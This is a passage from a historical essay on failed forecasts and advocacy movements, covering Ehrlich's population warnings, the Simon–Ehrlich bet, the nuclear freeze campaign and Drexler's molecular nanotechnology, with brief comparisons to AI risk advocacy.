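| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

In 1975 the formula underestimated the population. Its forecast for 2000, forty years after publication, was still within about 12 per cent, although population growth had been slowing since the late 1960s. The formula's good fit to past data did not keep it accurate once the birth rate changed.

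Technocracy's main forecast was closer to unfalsifiable. The Forum post describes repeated proclamations that the price system was about to collapse, none of which said precisely when, and treats them as a warning for forecasts of advanced AI. A vague forecast is hard to refute clearly, but listeners still notice that nothing has happened. Hubbert, a Technocrat, did better in 1956, when he forecast that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and did not exceed that level until shale drilling raised it nearly half a century later.

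The Ehrlichs defended themselves partly by saying they had been early. The encyclopaedia article *The Population Bomb* quotes their later admission that their scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing". If famine had only been delayed, hunger should have been getting worse, but the same article reports that the undernourished share of the world's population fell from 33 per cent to about 16 per cent between the book's publication and 2010. Kovarik recounts that Ehrlich also argued in 2009 that the book had been "way too optimistic", because of problems such as climate change and toxic pollution. These may be very serious, but they are different problems and don't make the forecast of famine correct.

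### Did the warnings avert the famine?

The more interesting defence is that the warnings worked. Ehrlich argued that he issued them to prevent horrific outcomes, according to Population Connection, the group he helped to found in 1968 as Zero Population Growth. Warnings can work this way, and the forecasts of ozone loss are the usual example. The defence holds here only if people acted on the warnings in time and their actions were capable of preventing mass starvation.

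Family planning reduces births, but it could not have done so fast enough to prevent a famine on the scale Ehrlich described. In Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, half of the villages received home visits offering contraception from 1977, and their fertility soon fell about 15 per cent below that of the other villages. The world had about 120 million births a year in the 1970s. Even if the movement had cut that number by 15 per cent throughout the decade, there would have been 180 million fewer children by 1980, or 4 per cent of the world's population. Those children would all have been under ten and eaten less than adults, so the saving in food would have been less than 4 per cent.

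World population reached nearly 5 billion by 1985, roughly what UN demographers had projected in the 1960s. Farmers were able to feed the larger population mainly because of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield wheat and rice along with fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

This gives the defence some support, because older fears about population had helped to start that work. The Rockefeller Foundation began its wheat programme in Mexico in 1943, and in 1960 it joined the Ford Foundation in setting up a rice institute in the Philippines. Norman Borlaug, who led the wheat research, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that it had brought only a temporary reprieve, a view Ehrlich shared. So people who worried about overpopulation did help to prevent hunger, mostly by growing more food.

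None of that justifies Ehrlich's own forecast. The research was decades old when he wrote, and India had imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966. Population Connection calls the jump in yields unforeseeable, but Ehrlich left no room for surprises when he wrote in the prologue that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Since he had ruled out every remedy, the success of one doesn't show that his forecast was useful.

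The case for crediting the movement with lower fertility is somewhat better. In 2008, Ehrlich attributed falling birth rates to women's education and jobs, access to contraception, and the rising cost of children, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*. The movement paid for much of the contraception. The other causes would probably have lowered fertility without it, though more slowly.

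### The wager over five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought people would always find substitutes for scarce materials, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. If the same quantities were worth more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

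Simon may just have picked a good decade. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) tested the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98 periods (61.2 per cent), with an average gain of 10.5 per cent. He would also have won 59 per cent of the 25-year periods. The decade of the actual bet was among the fifteen worst for him.

But those 98 periods overlap heavily. The one that began in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with the one that began in 1951, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count in which Simon would have won bets on five of the century's ten decades, and a single bet on the whole century. With five wins in ten, Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 24 to 76 per cent for his chance of winning a ten-year bet, which is too wide to show whether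 he was more likely to win or lose. The data also end in 2007, during a boom in metal prices.

The terms of the bet may partly explain how Ehrlich could win most decades but lose over the whole century. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $200 of each becomes $400 and $100, a total gain of $100. If both prices then return to where they started over the next decade, a new bet with $200 on each gains another $100, although neither metal costs more than it did at the start. Equal stakes therefore favour the person betting on a rise whenever prices swing like this.

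*Better lucky than good* treats the wager as a short sale by Simon, a trade that pays if an asset's price falls. Seen this way, Simon's risk is clearer, since he could win at most $1,000 but his possible loss had no limit. The prices of any five materials can also move differently from the rest. A bet on a broader basket would have depended less on luck, though Ehrlich would have lost that too in the 1980s.

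The blog post *Truth Serum* dismisses the argument that Simon won by luck, because both men accepted the measure beforehand. That is a fair reason not to change the rules after losing, but the price of tungsten was still a poor test of whether people would starve. Ehrlich later offered a second bet on 15 environmental and social trends, including temperature, carbon dioxide and cropland per person. Simon refused, saying that most of them measured conditions rather than human welfare. A later analysis found that he would have lost 11 of the 15. The first bet became famous and hurt Ehrlich's reputation, but it settled very little about the limits to growth.

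### When Prophecy Fails

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. No saucer came, and Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists' classic account of the group, reports that members who had avoided publicity then began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when facts contradict their beliefs and may respond by defending the beliefs harder.

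If *When Prophecy Fails* were right, a failed forecast could strengthen a movement. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date, and Riecken's own notes from 18 December describe "a great deal of proselytizing". Afterwards the group dissolved, and in 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy.

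The researchers had also interfered in what they were studying. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then came back and said his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer made up psychic messages.

Some of the best evidence against *When Prophecy Fails* was available without archival research. The book counted only 8 of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan as heavily committed, yet a year later Festinger wrote that the group's 25 to 30 members had "believed completely". Kelly is less convincing on what members privately thought, since people can stop mentioning a belief without giving it up. One leading follower suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which is rather like the reinterpretation Festinger's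 theory predicts. The historian Aaron Gulyas makes a related objection in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that the leaders' belief in flying saucers deepened after the prophecy failed. He also doubts that the book's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance much.

Kelly lists studies of other groups, including Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies did not produce a burst of recruiting and in some cases reduced it. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025), a companion article, argues that failed prophecies most often end the group, and that scholars missed this because groups that survive are easier to find. The same bias inflates the success rates of protest movements. Kelly adds that groups do better if their prophecy rests on a source that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than if it rests on one leader's revelations.

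That last finding fits both movements surprisingly well, even though a small saucer cult is a poor model for a UN agency. Technocracy depended on Scott and his charts, and once Columbia withdrew its name, the public had no one else to trust. Population control drew on censuses and on demography, an established academic subject. Its supporters could drop Ehrlich's dates and still argue that slower growth would help poor countries, or that many women wanted contraception and couldn't get it. Either argument could justify continuing the same programmes.

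The two movements also differed in money, opponents and aims, so we can't tell from these two cases which difference mattered most. But population control shows that a movement can keep its influence after its forecasts fail, and that keeping it can be worse than losing it. Technocracy's mistake did little harm outside the movement because no government adopted its plan. Governments did act on the fear of overpopulation, and in less than two years India sterilised millions of people, many by force.

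## The nuclear freeze: mass support that did not become law

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s won the support of most Americans, but the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze. The campaign wanted both countries to simultaneously and verifiably stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, reports that five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent and average opposition of 20 per cent.

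### "Simple, effective and bilateral"

Randall Forsberg had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and was studying arms control at MIT when she wrote the freeze proposal in 1979. American peace groups were then asking their own government to stop building nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both countries to stop. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, she explained that to involve people, the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral".

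The freeze was easier to understand than existing arms control. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, set separate ceilings for several kinds of missile and bomber. A voter could favour a freeze without knowing these details. Because the freeze would apply to both sides, supporters could also answer the charge that they wanted America to disarm alone.

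Forsberg argued in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* that the halt also had to be complete, because that made it easier to verify. If a treaty allows 1,000 missiles, an inspector has to count them all to know that there aren't 1,001, whereas if it allows no new ones, a single missile leaving a factory is a violation. Warheads were harder to verify because they are small and made indoors. The Texas Observer (1982) found experts divided on whether anyone could check that production had stopped.

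Part of the campaign's early support came from arms control specialists who had lost influence in Washington and now joined pacifists, who had never had any. SALT II had failed, Ronald Reagan had won the presidency promising a military build-up, and some of his officials talked about winning a nuclear war. David Meyer, a sociologist, argues in *How to Save the World* that mass movements against nuclear weapons tend to appear when experts on the losing side of a policy dispute turn to the public.

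Forsberg planned to sign up peace groups first, then large membership organisations, and to enter elections only later. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts instead put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980 and won in 59 of 62 towns. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it. On 12 June nearly a million people marched in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in American history. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and it passed in nine of them. Together with city and county votes, these referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. The main churches, apart from the fundamentalist ones, endorsed the freeze, as did the AFL-CIO, the national union federation.

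### Reductions instead of a freeze

A freeze would have cancelled most of Reagan's new weapons, including the ten-warhead MX missile and the missiles that NATO planned to station in Western Europe. His communications director recalled that officials saw the campaign as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". After Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, the White House set up a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to speak against it around the country. Reagan said in November that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

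Reagan also began to talk like the campaigners. In April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters against nuclear war that he was with them. In May he proposed the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, or START. As the name indicated, the goal was to reduce arsenals, which went further than the limits sought in earlier negotiations or the freeze sought by the campaigners.

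This gave members of Congress a way to vote against the freeze without voting for the arms race. In June the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the freeze and instead backed Reagan's proposal to cut warheads by a third (The Christian Science Monitor, *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal*, 1982). In August the House made a similar switch by 204 votes to 202 (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, 1982).

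The Democrats gained seats that November, partly because of the freeze but probably more because of a recession. When the resolution returned to the House in 1983, members debated it for 42 hours over six days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Opponents tried to let Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own arms reductions, and lost by only 215 to 209, according to Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*.

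The House passed the non-binding resolution on 4 May by 278 to 149, but by then it was much weaker than Forsberg's proposal. According to Voteview's summary, it left negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze, exempted submarines, and made everything subject to keeping the two sides' forces equal. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes a late amendment under which any freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time. In a statement the next day (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan welcomed that amendment and called the resolution "greatly improved", but he said it was too inconsistent to interpret and refused to support it.

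During that debate, on 23 March, Reagan had proposed a defence that would shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The plan, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, addressed the same fear as the freeze. It seemed to require neither trust in the Soviet Union nor an agreement with it, and it let Reagan say that he wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete while his opponents wanted to keep them at their present number. The technology did not exist, but voters who wanted protection from nuclear war now had the president's proposal as an alternative to the freeze.

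Congress came closest to adopting a freeze on 31 October, when, as Voteview records, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment.

### What the support was worth

Congress could refuse to pay for weapons, even though it could not negotiate with Moscow. On 24 May 1983, less than three weeks after the freeze vote, the House backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, which had advised building the MX missile. Reagan thanked members of both parties for the vote in another statement held by the Reagan Library. In July the House voted 220 to 207 against an amendment to remove the money for buying the missile, according to Voteview.

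The two votes give a rough measure of how firm support for the freeze was. The freeze got 278 votes in May, and cancelling the MX missile got 207 in July. So at least 71 of the freeze's supporters, about a quarter, did not vote to cancel a weapon that a freeze would have banned. They could tell some constituents that they wanted to end the arms race and others that they had kept America strong.

Voters could also favour the freeze and still back a president who opposed it. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 59 per cent of the vote and 49 states. If 72 per cent of those who voted still supported the freeze, then at least 31 in every 100 voters favoured it and voted for Reagan, who had blocked it. By then the public was more worried about the economy, according to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*.

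Polls don't show what people would give up to get a policy, which is also a reason for care with polls on AI. The Anti-Saloon League had probably never had 72 per cent of the public behind it, but it had voters who would desert a candidate over alcohol alone, and candidates knew it. The freeze campaign could fill Central Park but could not threaten many seats. One antinuclear group did raise money for sympathetic candidates. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, much of the money went on the group's own overheads, and none of its winning candidates had been in a particularly close race.

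Press coverage fell quickly after 1983 and money became scarcer, probably only partly because of boredom. Meyer argues that people stop mobilising once political institutions appear able to manage a problem, so a government that responds to a movement makes it harder to sustain. Reagan campaigned in 1984 as "a born-again arms controller" (Meyer, *Froze and reversed the arms race*, Politics Outdoors blog, 2026). He had not conceded a freeze, but people who had marched because he seemed reckless had less reason to march again.

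In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, a disarmament group founded thirty years earlier. The merged organisation, now called Peace Action, still exists.

### Who brought about the treaty of 1987

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December of that year. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty was the first agreement to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons, though it was not a freeze.

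Wittner credits the movement with a large share of this. In his account, Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors made, and changed course because protesters and then Gorbachev left him little choice. Wittner's best evidence is a remark Reagan made to his secretary of state in the autumn of 1983. If "things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", Reagan said, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

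That remark also fits the theory that Reagan acted on his own beliefs. In *Dreams for a Decade*, Freeman uses newly declassified documents to argue that both Reagan and Gorbachev wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and that abolitionists in government and in protest movements together moved the superpowers from limiting arms to reducing them. If Reagan disliked the earlier treaties because they left the arsenals in place, he could oppose both SALT II and the freeze and still sign the INF Treaty without changing his mind. In that case, public pressure would have affected the timing of his actions more than his goals.

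The timing of the treaty supports accounts that centre on Gorbachev. Protest peaked in 1982 and 1983 and produced no agreement. In late 1983 the Soviets walked out of the talks because new American missiles were arriving in Europe. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and the treaty followed within three years, when the American movement was already small. But the two governments had agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, so Gorbachev can't be why Reagan returned to negotiations.

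The protesters may have influenced Gorbachev's ideas. He said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, and Wittner describes his frequent meetings with Western campaigners, including leaders of the freeze. His word alone is weak evidence, because a Soviet leader had reasons to flatter Western peace groups. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes a broader case, tracing the influence of scientists' and doctors' networks on Soviet policy from Khrushchev's time onwards.

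Meyer claims less for the movement than Wittner does. In his view, the movement pushed the Reagan administration back towards arms control, which later gave Gorbachev room for his reforms. Meyer does not expect politicians' memoirs to confirm this, because leaders rarely admit that protest influenced them on national security. He looks instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protest. This method is sensible, but its conclusions depend on how well the historian has ruled out other explanations.

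Political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) focuses on a narrower outcome, the American decision to seek arms talks. He argues that protest can influence that decision by making politicians fear losing their seats, strengthening sympathetic factions in Congress, or supplying ideas that officials adopt. This claim is easier to defend than one about treaties, because a treaty also requires the other government to agree.

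Even the decision to talk had more than one cause. Reagan committed to negotiating over missiles in Europe in May 1981, before the freeze had become a national movement. History News Network quotes him later recalling that his secretary of state wanted early talks partly because of growing support for disarmament in West Germany and elsewhere in Europe. European protesters and nervous allied governments deserve more credit for those talks than Forsberg's American campaign does. Her campaign more plausibly influenced Reagan's START proposal, which he made two months after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their freeze resolution.

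Historians' sympathies make the dispute harder to settle. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that histories of Reagan mostly play down the freeze, while former members of the movement dominate the writing about it. Henry Maar's book *Freeze!* credits the movement with changing the administration's rhetoric and policy. The reviewer who praised the book for the Arms Control Association counted himself among the writers who had already argued the same thing.

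The movement's most plausible contribution to the treaty came through the zero option, Reagan's November 1981 offer not to deploy new missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped the ones they already had there. Wilson Center's account of a talk by Wittner links this offer to public opposition. Some of the officials who supported it expected Moscow to refuse, which it did until Gorbachev accepted much the same terms in 1987, making it awkward for Washington to back out. If this account is right, the mostly European protesters helped bring about an offer that the Soviets accepted only under a new leader.

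Both sides in the American debate made forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Reagan had warned that passing the freeze resolution would make progress on arms control difficult if not impossible, but the House passed it and he signed a treaty four and a half years later. Campaigners had said a freeze was a necessary first step to reductions, but the reductions came without one. Their fear that the new missiles would make nuclear war more likely is harder to judge, because the absence of a war doesn't show that the risk was low.

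Ten years after Forsberg's call there was still no freeze. The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992, just before a moratorium that Hatfield had helped to write became law, and it had stopped making new warheads by then, but it went on deploying Trident II submarine missiles throughout the 1990s. Wittner is therefore too generous in writing that the superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s and that the campaign had thus achieved its aims. Gamson would have coded the outcome as pre-emption if the treaties count as what the campaign asked for, and as collapse if they don't.

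### What is left of the treaties

| Treaty | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| INF (1987) | Abolished ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | The United States withdrew in August 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Cut long-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | Would ban all nuclear tests | Never entered into force |
| New START (2010) | Capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

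The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. The United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned, and American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China. By then, no movement as large as the freeze existed to defend it.

New START was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year, without inspections. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not reply before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the treaty's last day, the two sides reportedly reached an understanding to act in good faith and spend six months discussing an update. Hours later Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, as Albertson (2026) recounts in *Taking a Deep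 Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*.

Nothing has replaced it. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and agreed no steps towards limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always rejected three-way reduction talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. It is unclear whether the omission is significant.

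The three presidents did reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan began using that sentence in 1982, when the freeze campaign was at its height. He and Gorbachev endorsed it together in 1985, and five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Leaders have kept repeating it even though every treaty that limited their weapons has ended, probably because it doesn't commit them to any action.

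The cuts themselves have lasted better. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now, and a country that wants to return to its old numbers will have to pay to build more. But no law now stops the United States or Russia from doing so. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, responded to the Shenzhen meeting by proposing that the three countries, with Britain and France, begin by freezing the size of their nuclear forces.

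## Molecular nanotechnology: a field that lost its name and its funding to others

Unlike the freeze campaign, which opposed existing weapons, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler warned about machines that had not been built and still do not exist. In 1981 he proposed making complex objects by mechanically holding reactive molecules in position, so that each bond would form where the designer wanted it. Chemists normally mix vast numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called the proposed machines assemblers and the field nanotechnology, after the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, but Drexler made it famous.

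Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes the book's claim that assemblers could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", so they could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, 36 doublings would turn a single assembler into 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. In less than two days, they would outweigh the Earth unless they ran out of material or energy first. The nickname for this scenario was "grey goo".

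Drexler wanted the research to go ahead. He thought somebody would inevitably build assemblers, and that the United States and its allies should work on them vigorously because they could be abused. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a small Californian non-profit, to prepare society for the technology. They called for a serious research programme and early public planning, neither of which would have cost any existing industry anything.

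Some powerful people were interested. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes a 1992 Senate hearing where Al Gore, days before becoming Bill Clinton's running mate, questioned Drexler and seemed to know the subject well. By 1996, ten years after the book, Drexler had published a technical treatise, *Nanosystems*, and Foresight was holding regular conferences, but no government had a programme to build assemblers.

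### A definition by size

In 2000 the Clinton administration launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. It defines nanotechnology by size, as understanding and controlling matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres. Making finer particles for sunscreen or smaller transistors can meet that definition, and far more people were doing such work than designing assemblers. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* notes that carbon nanotubes and structures folded from DNA both count as nanotechnology, although neither lets anyone program a machine to make large objects with atomic precision. Drexler eventually called his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

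The initiative grew quickly.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.46 billion | Spending |
| 2005 | $0.81 billion | Ceiling set by Congress for five agencies |
| 2008 | $1.02 billion | Ceiling set by Congress for five agencies |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | President's request |
| 2026 | $1.45 billion | President's request |

The *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* puts total funding for the National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001 at over $45 billion, including the record request for 2025. Very little of this went to work Drexler would have recognised as a step towards a molecular assembler.

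In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy drew on Drexler's warnings but concluded that researchers should give up the most dangerous technologies, which was the opposite of what Drexler wanted. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* then showed the public a swarm of deadly nanomachines. When the U.S. House held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, the briefing paper cited Joy.

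This alarmed scientists who were seeking money for more ordinary research. One of the most prominent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley had become interested in the field by reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991. By 2003 he was telling people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology. Scientists in his position had a reason to hope that assemblers were impossible, since nobody would then need to fear them, but that doesn't make their chemistry wrong.

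### Fingers, enzymes and conveyor belts

Smalley raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to place one atom precisely, a machine must also control the atoms around it, so it needs many fingers. Because the fingers are made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atom being placed would stick to them. Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed a full exchange that December, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003).

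Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted this, but pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work in water. Living things can't make steel or crystalline silicon, so an assembler that used the same chemistry could not make a laser or a radio. If the assembler worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

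Drexler then described a factory that would work without enzymes. Tiny conveyors would carry molecules to mechanical arms, which would press them together in the right position. Keeping the molecules apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. By his calculations, each arm could perform about a million reliable operations a second. The factory would also be very productive for its weight, because an arm a millionth the length of an ordinary one, moving at the same speed, completes its stroke a million times as often.

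In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but not the one you want, because all the nearby atoms can move. Guiding them along the right path, he argued, takes something very like an enzyme. He had never seen a convincing argument that Drexler could rely on more than "a very, very short list" of reactions. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the children were deeply worried.

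Drexler was right that he had not proposed the fingers Smalley objected to. Smalley's question about which reactions would work was harder, and Drexler could answer it only with theory and an analogy to ordinary chemistry, because there were hardly any experiments. KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) reports that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group sympathetic to Drexler, concluded that Smalley had failed to show why the machines could not work. That conclusion seems correct, but it falls far short of showing that anybody could build them.

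### The study that Congress dropped

Drexler had been asking for an independent scientific review, and in 2003 he nearly got one. In May the House voted 405 to 19 for a bill to put the federal programme into law (NIH, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*). The bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. If it was, the study would estimate when it might become possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda (U.S. House of Representatives, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, 2003).

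The final law, the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", which nobody doubted was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a pattern, as they do when water freezes.

A trade group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had asked for the change. In *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (Semiconductor Digest, 2004), the alliance's Nathan Tinker said its leaders had raised the study with Senator John McCain's staff. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with fairly demonstrable market potential within about 15 years. Tinker also doubted that anyone would learn much from the study. Its suggested budget was $5 million, or 0.14 per cent of the roughly $3.68 billion the act authorised over four years.

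The alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, said that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions", as Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reports. Congress had dropped the question of whether self-replicating machines could exist, but it still wanted advice on how to control them. The act kept a separate study of responsible development, which was to cover such machines and their release into nature.

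An opinion piece in The New Atlantis argued that politicians were funding Drexler's vision, not stain-resistant trousers. It quoted a Texas congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". The quote is good evidence of his own motives, but the nanotechnology bill's main sponsor in the House called the field "a key to future economic prosperity", according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). Most members might have supported the funding for better chips and materials alone.

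This counts as an unusual kind of capture. Other people took over the name and a budget that Drexler's promises had probably helped to raise, and used both for different goals. They never took over the Foresight Institute, and the federal money had never belonged to Drexler. He had promoted a programme whose goals he could not control, and AI safety groups with close ties to AI companies risk doing the same.

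### Grey goo, revised

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They argued that manufacturing would not require free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could make the parts for a second factory, and the two could make parts for two more, so production could still keep doubling. But each factory would stay where its owner put it and need a supply of chemicals, power and instructions. A runaway replicator was possible in theory, but somebody would have to build it on purpose, and with great difficulty. "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" was more concerned with deliberate misuse of the technology, for example to make weapons.

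This was less of a reversal than it looked, because Drexler had been calling grey goo extremely unlikely for about a decade, according to *Notes & Briefs* in The New Atlantis. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from competition between countries. He was probably right, but he had given the public the scenario himself, and the revision came six months after the act. By October, a *Wired* profile, *The incredible shrinking man* (Regis, 2004), described him as an industry outcast.

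### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) went beyond the self-assembly study that Congress had requested. It quickly found that self-assembly was feasible, then also considered molecular manufacturing.

One of the problems it discussed was error. If each step in building something fails with probability *p*, and there are *n* steps, then the share of products without a fault is

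(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and a product takes ten million steps, only about one product in 22,000 comes out perfect. Living cells and ordinary factories handle this by checking parts and throwing out the bad ones, and a nanofactory would have to do the same.

The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at the atomic scale. In 2004, scientists associated with an Australian quantum-computing project had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, though the work was very slow and difficult. The committee calculated that if the smallest features on manufactured chips kept halving every five years or so, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or the mid-2040s.

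The committee found that the reliability of Drexler's factories was very difficult to predict and that there seemed to be no experiments to support such predictions. It recommended such experiments, and the Foresight Institute quoted the passage with approval. This was a much fairer hearing than Drexler had received in 2003. The Department of Energy later paid for a few small projects, but no large programme followed.

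### Why some young fields grow

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, examined molecular nanotechnology and several other young fields for Open Philanthropy. He picked cases mostly because they resembled the AI risk field of 2016 and had good sources. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories, but he studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly and warned that his impressions of the other fields were more likely to be mistaken. For example, he dates the National Nanotechnology Initiative to 2003, three years too late.

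In his account, nanotechnology's advocates courted the general public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of chemists. The chemists resented the attention, wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money, and worked to keep the newcomers out. The dates only partly fit this account. Drexler's first paper was technical and came five years before his popular book, but *Nanosystems* came six years after the popular book.

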